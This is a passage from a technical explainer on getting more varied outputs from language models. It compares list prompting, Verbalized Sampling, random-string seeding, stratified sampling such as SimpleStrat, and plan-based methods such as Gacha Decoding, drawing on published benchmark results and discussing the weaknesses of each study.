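The CorrSynth paper compared its method with ordinary prompting on four tasks (news topics, Indian headlines, humorous product questions and film reviews). With the small model Phi-3 Mini generating the texts, contrasting texts within each category lowered the average Self-BLEU from 36.7 to 17.6, close to the 18.2 of real data. Classifiers trained on the synthetic texts had an average accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary prompting and 88.7% for real data. Most of the gain over ordinary prompting came from the humor task, where accuracy rose from 68.5% to 84.7%, while the other three tasks improved by 1 to 2 points.

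The paper's text reports improvements on every measure, but its results show that MAUVE fell with Phi-3 Mini. This score, which measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, went from 82.2 to 81.3, and to 78.1 when the researchers also contrasted texts across categories. With the larger Mixtral model, it rose from 82.6 to 90.1, and to 91.9 with the cross-category contrast.

CorrSynth needs the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, so it doesn't work with commercial models that return only text. Users of those models can still generate a pool of texts and select from it, since clustering and determinants need only the finished texts and their embeddings. But these users don't have the texts' probabilities, so they need another measure of quality.

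## Asking for many answers in one call: lists, stated probabilities and random strings

Users who can't see a model's probabilities can also ask for several answers at once and let the model coordinate them.

### How a list avoids repeats

When a model writes the second item of a list, the first item is already part of its input. The probability of a whole list is

p(list) = p(answer 1 | prompt) × p(answer 2 | prompt, answer 1) × p(answer 3 | prompt, answers 1 and 2) × …

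In independent sampling, the probability of each answer depends only on the prompt. Suppose the fruit model is asked to list four different fruits and has just written "apple". The probability that the next item is apple may fall from 70% to almost zero, which leaves more for banana, orange and mango. If the model never repeated a fruit and kept the other fruits' probabilities in the same proportions, listing four fruits would be equivalent to drawing four without replacement.

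A list can also avoid near-copies, because a capable model can treat "An apple" and "One apple" as the same answer. No rule enforces this, so the result depends on how well the model follows the instruction. Lists change the marginal distribution too. In a list of four different fruits that includes mango, mango makes up a quarter of the answers, although its probability in a single draw is 4%.

The table shows how four prompting methods might apply to the fruit example.

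| Method | Sample prompt | Answers per call |
|---|---|---|
| List prompting | "Name four different fruits, numbered 1 to 4." | several |
| Iterative prompting | "Name a fruit. It must differ from these: apple, banana." | one |
| Verbalized Sampling | "Name four fruits, and give the probability of each as a reply to 'Name a fruit'." | several |
| String Seed of Thought | "Write a long random string. Use all of it to choose a fruit, show your working, then name the fruit." | one |

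### Lists and iterative prompts on math problems

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two methods with independent sampling on GSM8K's school math problems. The researchers used five Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and kept the decoding settings the same. Each problem has one correct answer, so they looked for variety in the calculations. A larger model extracted the arithmetic steps from each solution, such as 9 × 2 = 18, and the researchers computed what share of the steps in each set of solutions were unique. The table gives the results for three of the models.

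| Model | Method | Solutions per problem | Average accuracy | Problems with at least one correct solution | Unique steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Independent | 4.77 | 91% | 95% | 33% |
| | List | 3.90 | 90% | 91% | 56% |
| | Iterative | 4.75 | 87% | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | Independent | 4.23 | 91% | 93% | 35% |
| | List | 2.81 | 90% | 91% | 64% |
| | Iterative | 4.87 | 91% | 92% | 80% |
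| Qwen3-14B | Independent | 4.90 | 94% | 96% | 32% |
| | List | 3.58 | 92% | 94% | 57% |
| | Iterative | 4.96 | 73% | 83% | 59% |

List prompting and iterative prompting both gave more varied calculations than independent sampling in all five models. However, the budgets that the researchers describe as matched were only loosely matched. They wanted five solutions from iterative prompting and independent sampling, but let the model choose the number in the list prompt. The lists contained two to four solutions on average. Smaller sets tend to have a higher share of unique steps, which exaggerates the advantage of lists. The evidence for iterative prompting is stronger because it returned about as many solutions as independent sampling.

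The extra variety did not help the models solve more problems. For all five models, independent sampling produced at least one correct solution to the largest share of problems. Troshin and colleagues note that part of the lost accuracy came from answers that software failed to read.

The methods also differ in speed. Independent calls can run at the same time on many machines. A list takes one call, and the model can reason once for all its answers, but the output gets long. Iterative prompting needs one call after another, each with a longer prompt, though it lets the user set the exact number of answers.

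### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling to counter the effects of typicality bias, people's preference for familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the sample prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might give the first joke a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25. The idea is that asking for a distribution should produce a range of jokes instead of the most typical one, which is what the model gives when asked for a single joke.

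The user can then draw one joke according to the stated probabilities. If the user instead keeps all five and ignores the probabilities, the method is list prompting with an extra instruction. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would tell each joke.

It is unclear whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared plain lists with lists that state probabilities, on simple questions with many correct answers, using two versions of each prompt. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, plain lists covered 93% of the possible answers in one version and 76% in the other. Adding probabilities changed these figures to 87% and 78%, so the version of the prompt mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, stating probabilities raised coverage from 92% to 94% in one version and from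 83% to 89% in the other.

### String Seed of Thought

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) instead uses a separate call for each answer, so the answers remain independent. In each call, the model first writes a random string and then uses it to choose an answer, which is meant to spread out the marginal distribution of a single answer.

Suppose the model numbers apple, banana, orange and mango from 0 to 3 and writes the string "k7Q". Computers store these characters as the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so the answer is mango. The models Misaki and Akiba tested came up with this procedure themselves, and often used a more complicated formula when the options were supposed to have unequal probabilities.

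The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because adding many characters evens out their biases. For a choice among M options, where M is a prime number and the characters are independent,

distance from an even choice ≤ ½ × √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the amount of probability that would have to move to make every remainder of character i equally likely. The limit applies to the true probabilities, so frequencies measured from a finite number of draws also include some random error. If the model chooses between heads and tails, and each character's code is odd 60% of the time, every dᵢ is 0.1. One character gives a 60–40 split, but four characters bring each probability within 0.08 percentage points of 50%. A model's characters are not independent, but a second theorem gives a similar result for dependent characters if the model combines them in a suitable way.

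The method worked well for choices with specified probabilities. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 had to pick one of nine options 36% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, about 46% of its answers would have had to change to match those proportions. With random strings, the figure was 14%, close to the 13% that a random number generator gets by chance in 100 draws.

Strings of about 25 characters gave the best results. The error was 45% with 8 characters and 26% with about 140. The researchers attribute the error on long strings to arithmetic mistakes. Some small models did worse with strings than without them. A larger model, QwQ-32B, began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7, which biased the result whenever the model used only the first character.

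Misaki and Akiba also tested open-ended questions from NoveltyBench, with eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1. The utility score combines novelty and quality.

| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a unique answer, T = 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Request for a unique answer, T = 1 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Random string supplied from outside, T = 0.6 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
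| Random string written by the model, T = 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

Random strings gave the most diverse answers, but raising the temperature to 1 achieved more than half of that gain in diversity and had slightly higher utility. The researchers did not report results for random strings at temperature 1. For most questions, the model wrote a list of candidate answers and used the string to pick one. For creative tasks, it more often made a template and used parts of the string to fill in the details.

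### The June comparison

Two studies from 2026 tested these methods side by side and got conflicting results. In June, Zhang, Xin and Zhong compared direct (independent) sampling, Verbalized Sampling and random strings on stories, poems, debate points, chat requests and NoveltyBench. They used 41 prompts for debates and 100 for each of the other tasks. With each method, they generated 20 answers per prompt from each of four models at default settings. They scored the answers by GPT-5.3-Chat's ratings and by embedding distance, as in their high-temperature runs. They mainly wanted to test their own outline methods, in which the model plans each answer before writing it.

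On NoveltyBench, they also counted the different answers out of 20:

| Model | Direct sampling | Verbalized Sampling | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 15.25 | 9.76 | 4.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.87 | 11.55 | 11.18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14.48 | 9.69 | 9.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.96 | 11.01 | 6.03 |

Quality doesn't explain these differences. GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 7.30 out of 10 for quality with both direct sampling and Verbalized Sampling, and 6.88 with random strings.

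The judge, however, rated GPT-5-mini's Verbalized Sampling answers slightly more diverse than its direct ones, at 3.10 against 2.88, with random strings at 2.36. The ratings also depended on the task. In all four models, random strings got the highest diversity rating of the three methods for poems and the lowest for debate points.

The researchers also estimated how much of the variety in the random strings reached the answers. For Qwen3-4B, the share was below 1% on every task, so the strings had almost no measurable influence. This fits Misaki and Akiba's warning that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may not be able to use the strings properly, but it is weaker evidence about the larger models.

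### The October comparison

Geng and colleagues also tested list prompting, which the June study had left out. They used chat requests, 50 story prompts and 50 image prompts. Their main results cover four models, with 256 answers per prompt from the two commercial models and 512 from the two open-weight ones. They compared these methods with their own, Gacha Decoding, which makes a series of random choices before writing.

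They measured diversity with the Vendi score, counting only answers that passed their quality gate. For chat, they compared embeddings of the answers. For stories, a judge described eight features, such as genre, setting and main character, and the researchers scored the diversity of each feature separately, then averaged the scores. For images, they compared the finished pictures.

They also tried list lengths from 8 to 256 and chose 32 answers per list for chat and images and 8 for stories. They tuned Verbalized Sampling in the same way and got the same lengths, except that Inkling used 8 for every task because it returned too few answers when asked for more.

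| Task | Model | Direct sampling | List | Verbalized Sampling | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.84 | 7.87 | 4.10 | 2.89 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 1.94 | 7.19 | 5.11 | 2.05 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.62 | 10.27 | 7.49 | 3.77 |
| | Inkling Large | 2.75 | 13.69 | 4.15 | 4.69 |
| Stories | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.53 | 5.65 | 6.91 | 6.14 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 5.27 | 6.63 | 8.18 | 5.14 |
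| | GPT-OSS-120B | 6.26 | 3.90 | 6.43 | 6.42 |
| | Inkling Large | 6.39 | 3.71 | 6.71 | 6.35 |
| Images | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 | 3.58 | 4.07 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2.84 | 5.86 | 3.78 | 2.94 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.85 | 10.76 | 6.10 | 6.18 |
| | Inkling Large | 3.79 | 11.50 | 4.20 | 5.92 |

Lists beat Verbalized Sampling for chat and images with every model, perhaps because of how the prompts were worded. The list prompt asked for "meaningfully distinct" answers, while the Verbalized Sampling prompt told the model to "randomly sample the responses from the full distribution". A model that followed the second instruction literally would mostly repeat its most likely answer. The researchers discarded the stated probabilities, so they could not use them to adjust the mix of answers.

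Lists increased variety but lowered the share of valid chat answers. Compared with direct sampling, the share fell from 95% to 89% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 98% to 77% for Inkling.

Lists did worse than Verbalized Sampling on stories because fewer of the list stories passed the quality gate. With Claude Opus 4.8, 19% passed, compared with 47% for Verbalized Sampling. Before the gate, the list stories were more varied. The comparison was probably unfair to lists, because only the Verbalized Sampling prompt asked for about 400 words per story. The researchers included that instruction because the model otherwise wrote single sentences.

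### What could explain the disagreement

Verbalized Sampling beat direct sampling in all 12 combinations of model and task in October, but in June it gave fewer different answers on NoveltyBench with three of four models. List length is a likely reason for the difference. Zhang, Xin and Zhong do not report how many answers each call returned. If it was five, as in the coffee example, they needed four lists to get 20 answers, and those lists may have overlapped heavily. A single list of 32 would have supplied all 20.

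The advantage of lists over direct sampling also depends on the number of answers, because direct sampling soon yields few new ones. When Geng and colleagues sampled 512 chat answers from GPT-OSS-120B instead of 128, the effective number rose from 2.41 to 2.62 for direct sampling and from 7.62 to 10.27 for lists. A test with only 20 answers is therefore likely to show a smaller gap.

The models also differed, and GPT-5-mini already gave about 15 different answers out of 20 by direct sampling, which left little room for improvement. Greater capability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Verbalized Sampling lowered the count for every model in the June study except the smallest.

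The scores may also be unreliable. One NoveltyBench prompt is a request for a popular boy's name in Papua New Guinea. GPT-5-mini's 20 direct answers included John, Michael, David and Paul. Someone looking for a name would surely count those four as different, but the scoring program sorted all 20 answers into only two groups.

But the choice of score cannot easily explain the whole conflict. Both studies took chat requests from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind* and compared embeddings. In the June study, Verbalized Sampling lowered GPT-5-mini's average distance from 0.26 to 0.23, while in the October study it raised GPT-5.5's effective number from 1.94 to 5.11. The studies used different embedding models and formulas, but a reversal this large probably also reflects the list length or the language model tested.

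In June the model wrote its own random strings, while in October a program supplied a fresh 24-character string for each answer. This difference is unlikely to be the cause, because Misaki and Akiba found that the model's own strings worked slightly better.

A more plausible explanation is that the models used the strings to pick from a short list of candidates. If the list holds the same five candidates in every run, even a perfectly random choice can give at most five different answers. This limit would matter much more in a set of 20 than in Misaki and Akiba's sets of eight, and it would fit GPT-5-mini's count of 4.74. Neither study tested this explanation. Temperature may also have contributed, since Misaki and Akiba's main baseline used 0.6 and the June study used 1.

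### Why separate lists resemble one another

A model can avoid repeating an answer only if that answer is in its context. Each new list starts from the same prompt, with no record of earlier lists, so it tends to begin with the same likely answers. In the fruit example, if the model draws each list without replacement, apple appears in 94% of two-item lists, and two separate lists both contain it 88% of the time. On average, one list of four gives about 3.8 different fruits, two lists of two give 2.6, and four separate answers give 1.96.

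Only the randomness of token sampling makes one list differ from the next. Geng and colleagues removed that randomness with greedy decoding, which should make every list for a prompt identical. For 128 chat answers from GPT-OSS-120B, in four lists of 32, the effective number of answers fell from 7.62 to 4.71. The three lists after the first had therefore added only about three effective answers. This estimate is rough because greedy decoding can also damage the text. On stories, it produced so much nonsense that almost nothing passed the quality gate.

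Longer lists reduce the overlap, but Geng and colleagues explain that a model can list only so many options before they become poor or repetitive, and that it can't keep track of many long stories at once. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* describes the same problem for people on a long search, such as those who want to see many ideas before choosing one. Methods designed to vary a small set of answers start producing repeats long before these users have seen enough to decide.

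## Stratified sampling: dividing the answer space and drawing from each part

Someone who needs hundreds of answers can't get them all in one list, and separate lists tend to start with the same few ideas. One remedy is to divide the possible answers into groups and aim each request at one group. Survey statisticians call such groups strata and have sampled each one separately since at least the 1930s.

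### Proportional and equal allocation

Suppose students make up 10% of a town, workers 30% and retirees 60%, and a surveyor wants to ask 30 residents about a new bus line. A random sample has a 4% chance of including no students (0.9³⁰). To rule this out, the surveyor can set a number of interviews for each group and pick residents at random within it. Proportional allocation follows each group's share of the town, so the groups get 3, 9 and 18 interviews. Equal allocation gives each group 10, which provides a more precise estimate of the students' views but makes students a third of the sample.

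Equal allocation distorts the overall result unless the surveyor corrects for it. If 90% of students, 70% of workers and 50% of retirees support the bus line, support in the whole town is 60%, but the equal sample would show 70% on average. Weighting each group's result by its share of the population brings the figure back to 60%.

For a language model, the same choice determines the marginal distribution. If a share w of the draws goes to each of H strata, then

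p_new(answer) = w₁ × p(answer | stratum 1) + … + w_H × p(answer | stratum H)

When each stratum's weight w equals its original probability, every answer keeps its original probability. Equal allocation sets each w to 1/H, where H is the number of strata, which shifts probability from common strata to rare ones.

### Four fruits from four strata

In the fruit example, an engineer who knows the valid answers can make each fruit its own stratum. Proportional allocation would give apple 2.8 of every four draws, so it could do no better than evenly spaced random numbers. Equal allocation gives each fruit one draw, so all four always appear. Mango's share of the answers rises from 4% to 25%, and apple's falls from 70% to 25%.

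Real strata are usually coarser. Suppose the engineer only separates tropical fruits (banana and mango) from the others (apple and orange) and takes two draws from each stratum. Apple still makes up seven eighths of its stratum, so many sets contain it twice. The table assumes that draws from a stratum never produce nonsense.

| Method | Apple's share | Mango's share | Different fruits in four draws |
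|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 70% | 4% | 1.96 |
| Two strata, two draws from each | 44% | 11% | 2.55 |
| Four strata, chosen at random for each draw | 25% | 25% | 2.73 |
| Four strata, one draw from each | 25% | 25% | 4 |

The last two methods have the same marginal distribution. Choosing a random stratum for each draw keeps the draws independent, so they can still repeat a fruit. A fixed quota for each stratum prevents repeats, but requires a program to keep count.

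With open-ended requests, nobody has a complete list of answers to divide, so the engineer can ask the language model to suggest strata and then add a description of one stratum to each prompt. The model may follow that description only loosely, and adding it may also change the relative probabilities of answers within that stratum.

### SimpleStrat

Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleStrat*, automated this procedure for questions with many correct answers. One of their examples is "Name a US State", to which GPT-4 gave California a probability of 87%. Their method has three stages:

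1. The model proposes properties that about half of the valid answers have, as in the game of twenty questions. For US states, these might be lying east of the Mississippi River and lying south of the Missouri Compromise Line. The model also checks each property against examples and drops any that mention a possible answer.
2. The model estimates the share of valid answers that have each property, after writing reasons for a high and a low estimate. It then removes redundant properties and keeps at most three, which define up to eight strata.
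3. For each answer, a program draws a stratum at random according to the estimated shares and adds its properties to the prompt.

The first two stages need to run only once per question. The third draws a new stratum for every answer, so it works like the third row of the fruit table, without fixed quotas. The weights are meant to match each stratum's true share of valid answers rather than the model's original probabilities. California loses most of its probability because it is only one of many western states.

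The program calculates the probability of a stratum by multiplying the shares of its properties, as if they were independent. When they aren't, the result can be far off. For example, if the properties are "tropical" and "not tropical", each true of half the fruits, half of the draws go to empty strata. Wong and colleagues let the model reply "Invalid" in such cases, which triggers a new draw.

A new draw doesn't help when properties merely overlap. Suppose that of ten valid answers, four have both properties, four have neither, one has only the first, and one has only the second. Each property is true of half the answers, so each of the four strata gets a quarter of the draws. An answer alone in its stratum then comes up four times as often as one that shares its stratum with three others.

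To test the method, Wong and colleagues built CoverageQA, a set of 105 questions that average 28.7 valid answers. They chose ten of the questions by hand and generated the rest from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical generated question asks for a European country that uses the euro.

SimpleStrat was tested by asking GPT-4o each question 100 times and counting the share of valid answers that appeared at least once. The method raised this share by about 20 percentage points on the hand-picked questions, but by no more than about 5 points on the generated ones. The share of correct responses changed little. In one example, GPT-4o was asked 100 times to name a Great Lake at a temperature of 1.5. It named Lake Huron once and never named Lake Ontario. With SimpleStrat, all five lakes appeared.

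For four Llama 3 models, the researchers could calculate each answer's probability directly, so they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread over the valid answers, which is zero when the spread is perfectly even. SimpleStrat reduced the average divergence from 2.80 to 1.66 on the hand-picked questions and from 2.85 to 2.49 on the larger, generated set. The models' answers were still far from evenly spread, especially on the generated set.

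Because the strata are written out, a user can read and change them. Wong and colleagues mention baby names, for which one year's official US list had 18,993 different girls' names and 13,959 boys' names. Under proportional allocation, 58% of requests would be for a girl's name, but a user who wants equal numbers can set both shares to 50%. The researchers also recommend checking the strata in important applications, because the model's biases about race or gender may affect them.

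### Fixed quotas with newer models

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, adapted SimpleStrat to creative tasks and used equal allocation. The model proposed five broad directions for a task, and a program then requested 30 answers in each direction. The tasks were four story prompts, five requests for an unusual use of an everyday object, and three requests for a slogan.

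They also tested a one-sentence instruction to stand out from other responses to the same task. The table shows how much each change increased the average embedding distance between answers, compared with independent sampling.

| Model | Instruction alone | Five directions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

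The directions helped more than the instruction with every model. With both changes, an average of about seven answers covered the different kinds of idea as evenly as all 150 independent answers did. For GPT-5.4, this combination used 1.6 times as many tokens as independent sampling. Another method, which rewrote every answer after showing the model three earlier ones, reached almost the same diversity but used 3.7 times as many.

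Automatic quality scores held steady or improved when Ibrahim and colleagues used both changes. But for slogans, the main score only measured how rarely the slogans reused stock phrases, and no person rated any of the answers. The researchers also tried only one number of directions, so we don't know whether three or twenty would work better.

### Dividing the training data

Developers who can train a model can also divide the training examples instead of the answers. Wen and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt*, did this with 75,000 programming questions and answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained eight variants of CodeLlama 7B, each on a different part of the data. To generate several answers to a question, a program picks a variant at random for each one.

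The researchers divided the data with influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's error on a given test question. They wrote 12 test questions, kept the eight whose influence scores varied most across the data, and assigned each training example to the question it influenced most. The eight variants share one underlying model, and each has its own small set of additional weights trained with LoRA.

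Splitting the data barely reduced accuracy, because training on more data no longer helped. A single variant trained on 15% of the examples was about as accurate as one trained on all of them. The table shows results on two sets of short programming problems, with one attempt per problem for pass@1 and five for pass@5.

| Training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@5 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@5 |
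|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variant, all data (T = 0.1) | 50.0% | 56.4% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| Eight variants, random split | 50.2% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 70.4% |
| Eight variants, split by shared words | 50.3% | 66.7% | 60.3% | 71.2% |
| Eight variants, split by influence | 50.2% | 69.1% | 60.5% | 73.7% |

The eight variants used greedy decoding, so all their variety came from the differences in training. A random split accounted for more than half of the improvement in pass@5 on both tests. The influence functions added the rest but required several extra passes over the data.

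The comparison favors the eight variants, because the single variant's samples differ very little at a temperature of 0.1. At higher temperatures, the influence method still led on HumanEval, but by a smaller margin. Accuracy on single attempts also fell for all the methods, to about 46.5% at a temperature of 0.5.

Dividing the training data also guarantees less than dividing the answers, since two variants can still write the same program. Using more than eight variants did not increase diversity further. Keeping many variants available makes a model harder to serve.

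### Outlines and keyword combinations

The methods Zhang, Xin and Zhong designed for their June 2026 study need no training. Each method generates a different short plan for each answer, and the model then writes the answer from that plan in a separate call. In one method, Diverse Outline, the model writes all the plans in a single list. Each plan has four to six keywords for features such as tone, format and point of view, and the prompt limits any two plans to one shared keyword.

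In the Keyword method, the model names four dimensions along which answers could differ and suggests eight values for each. A plan combines one value from each dimension, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible plans. A program then selects plans by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. It uses Hamming distance, the number of dimensions on which two plans differ. For example, a first-person satirical letter about loss and a first-person satirical speech about loss differ only in format, so their distance is 1.

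With eight values per dimension, up to eight plans can differ from one another on every dimension. A ninth plan has to reuse a value on every dimension, though it can take those values from different earlier plans. The selection therefore works much like a quota on each dimension.

The table shows GPT-5.3-Chat's ratings of the short stories, out of 10.

| Model | Diversity: direct | Diversity: Keyword | Diversity: Diverse Outline | Quality: direct | Quality: Keyword | Quality: Diverse Outline |
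|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.96 | 6.16 | 8.71 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.31 | 6.93 | 8.07 | 8.21 | 8.40 | 8.16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.46 | 6.15 | 7.86 | 7.46 | 8.35 | 8.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.89 | 5.74 | 6.51 | 7.10 | 8.19 | 8.04 |

Diverse Outline had the highest diversity rating with every model, and planning usually raised quality as well. The diversity gains look smaller when software counts the different answers. On NoveltyBench, Diverse Outline raised the number of different answers out of 20 from 15.25 to 16.75 for GPT-5-mini and from 10.96 to 13.85 for Qwen3-4B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Keyword slightly lowered the number, from 17.87 to 17.41. Some of these counts had little room to rise, but the judge's ratings may also have depended heavily on differences in tone and format that do not make a new answer.

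### How much of a plan reaches the text

A set of varied plans is useless if the model ignores them. Zhang, Xin and Zhong therefore defined a transmission score:

transmission = (information the text gives about its plan) / (information in the plan)

Suppose the plan for a fruit is either "tropical" or "not tropical", with equal probability. The plan then contains one bit of information, the same as a coin flip. If the model always follows the plan, the answer reveals the plan and the score is 1. If the model answers "apple" regardless of the plan, the score is 0. If one answer in ten comes from the wrong group, and the specific fruit gives no further information about the plan, the score is 0.53.

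For longer texts, the researchers compared the probability of each text under its own plan with its average probability under ten other plans. A text that is much more likely under its own plan must owe something to that plan. They measured these scores with Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Diverse Outline | Keyword | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat requests | 0.552 | 0.464 | 0.003 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.006 |

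The score divides the text's information about the plan, per token of text, by the plan's own information, per token of plan. A score of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that about half of each outline's information reached the text. For a 25-token plan and a 250-token text, it would mean that the text contains 5.5 times as much information about the plan as the plan itself does, which is impossible. The result is inflated because ten other plans are too few to estimate how likely a long text is overall. The score is still useful for comparing methods, and the gap between outlines and random strings is very large.

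A more direct experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers forced the Keyword plans to share values on one, two, three, and then all four dimensions. As the plans became more alike, so did the answers, and the relationship was roughly linear.

### Gacha Decoding

Geng and colleagues took the idea further in October 2026 by choosing the parts of a plan one at a time. They named their method after Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy. To write one story about a dog, for example, it works like this:

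1. The model lists the open questions that would shape the story, such as the setting, the dog's role and the narrator, without answering them. It puts questions that depend least on the others first.
2. The model lists at least 32 settings, from a modern suburb to historical Japan.
3. A program picks one with a random number generator, giving every option the same chance.
4. The model lists at least 32 roles that suit a dog in the chosen setting, and the program picks again. This continues until every question has an answer.
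5. The model lists eight overall approaches that fit all the choices, and the program picks one.
6. In a fresh call, the model writes the story from the finished plan.

Geng and colleagues used four questions for stories and chat requests, and six for images. Each chat question had 24 options, which gives a chat request 24⁴ × 8, or about 2.7 million, possible paths, although many may lead to similar answers. Later lists of options depend on earlier choices, so they can contain ideas that a general list would miss. For example, once a story is set in ancient Rome, the model may suggest gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) uses a similar tree of decisions to vary the solutions a model trains on.

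Gacha Decoding's runs are independent of each other, so it sets no quotas. It gets its variety by flattening the marginal distribution of ideas while keeping the token temperature normal. This avoids the damage that flattening token probabilities does to the text, because every option on a list is supposed to be sensible.

The table compares Gacha Decoding with the best of the other methods in the same study. The diversity columns give the effective number of answers that passed the quality gate, and the last two columns give the share that passed. One of the other methods, persona prompting, asks the model to answer as an invented person picked at random from a large collection.

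| Task | Model | Best other method | Gacha Decoding | Passed: direct sampling | Passed: Gacha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.87 (list) | 13.12 | 95% | 80% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 7.19 (list) | 9.87 | 98% | 90% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 10.27 (list) | 15.01 | 92% | 64% |
| | Inkling Large | 13.69 (list) | 17.31 | 98% | 73% |
| Stories | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.37 (persona) | 11.84 | 80% | 98% |
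| | GPT-5.5 | 8.18 (Verbalized Sampling) | 11.10 | 83% | 99% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 8.95 (persona) | 12.84 | 75% | 77% |
| | Inkling Large | 8.95 (persona) | 12.12 | 89% | 52% |
| Images | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.78 (list) | 10.03 | 76% | 58% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 5.86 (list) | 7.29 | 78% | 69% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 10.76 (list) | 13.85 | 79% | 61% |
| | Inkling Large | 11.50 (list) | 13.40 | 80% | 58% |

Gacha Decoding had the highest diversity in all 12 comparisons. Geng and colleagues report similar or higher quality, but this is true only of the answers that passed. For chat, Gacha Decoding had 10% to 36% of its answers fail, compared with 2% to 8% for direct sampling, and a user who can't filter the answers would see the bad ones too. The clear exception is the two commercial models' stories, which planning made both better and more varied.

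Some of the new answers from Gacha Decoding were of a kind that no other method produced. When asked for a horror story about an apartment in Singapore, Claude wrote several in the second person with Gacha Decoding, but none in 256 attempts with any other method.

In a small trial, GPT-5.5 described proteins that might bind to eight medical targets, and another model turned the descriptions into structures. Gacha Decoding produced the most varied set of structures that passed a computer test of binding, though nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

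### What each step contributes

Geng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. These are the effective numbers for Claude Opus 4.8, with 128 answers per prompt:

| Version | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |
| The model picks from its own list | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
| The model makes each choice without a list | 5.73 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
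| The model lists complete plans | 7.61 | 8.20 | 7.54 |
| Each choice ignores the earlier ones | 7.96 | 8.40 | 8.09 |

The random number generator made the biggest difference. When the researchers instead asked the model to choose at random from its own list, it favored options near the middle, and diversity on chat requests fell by half, which made having a list no better than having none. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, with diversity falling from 8.24 to 3.95.

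Making later choices depend on earlier ones mattered less, and hardly at all for images, possibly because a picture's subject, lighting and style combine more freely than the parts of a story. The researchers' earlier test of random choices among tokens, at temperatures of 3 and 5, shows why the choices have to be between ideas rather than tokens.

If the variety comes from the random number generator, Gacha Decoding should also work without random token sampling. The researchers tested this with greedy decoding, which makes the first list of options the same in every run. The program still picks different options from that list, so the runs diverge from there. On chat requests, the effective number fell only from 10.08 to 9.62 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 11.29 to 10.62 for Qwen3.5-27B, and it did not change for Inkling Large.

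In the same experiment, the scores were much closer when Qwen3.5-27B ran at normal temperature. Plain lists scored 11.01 on chat requests and 8.42 on images, while Gacha Decoding scored 11.29 and 8.61. Gacha Decoding's advantage over a well-tuned list can therefore be very small when answers are short and the user needs only 128.

### Stronger models

Post-training usually makes direct answers less varied, but it also makes models better at following instructions. Geng and colleagues expected Gacha Decoding to benefit from that improvement. They tested five Qwen 3.5 models, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and compared the diversity of each model's answers with its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Models with higher scores gave more varied answers under Gacha Decoding on all three tasks, but less varied answers under direct sampling on the chat and image tasks.

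This is encouraging for users of newer models, but results from five models in one family can't isolate the cause. A model with a higher IFBench score probably also knows more and writes better, and either could lengthen its list of good options. The greedy decoding results are stronger evidence that the method does not depend on random token sampling.

### Extra calls and badly drawn strata

Because of its planning steps, Gacha Decoding needs seven model calls for each chat answer: one for the questions, four for the choices, one for the overall approach and one for the answer. With Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 such answers were as varied as 256 answers from lists. But the 55 answers take about 385 calls, while generating 256 answers in lists of 32 takes only eight, though each call is longer. The extra computation makes more sense for long stories, which don't fit well in a list, or when a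 person has to read every answer. SimpleStrat and the five-direction method need less computation because they reuse one set of strata for all answers.

The strata can be incomplete or overlap. If the model leaves a kind of answer off its lists, that kind stays missing however many times the program runs. If 10 of 24 suggested tones are slightly different kinds of comedy, about 42% of the answers will be comic, even though each tone is equally likely to be chosen.

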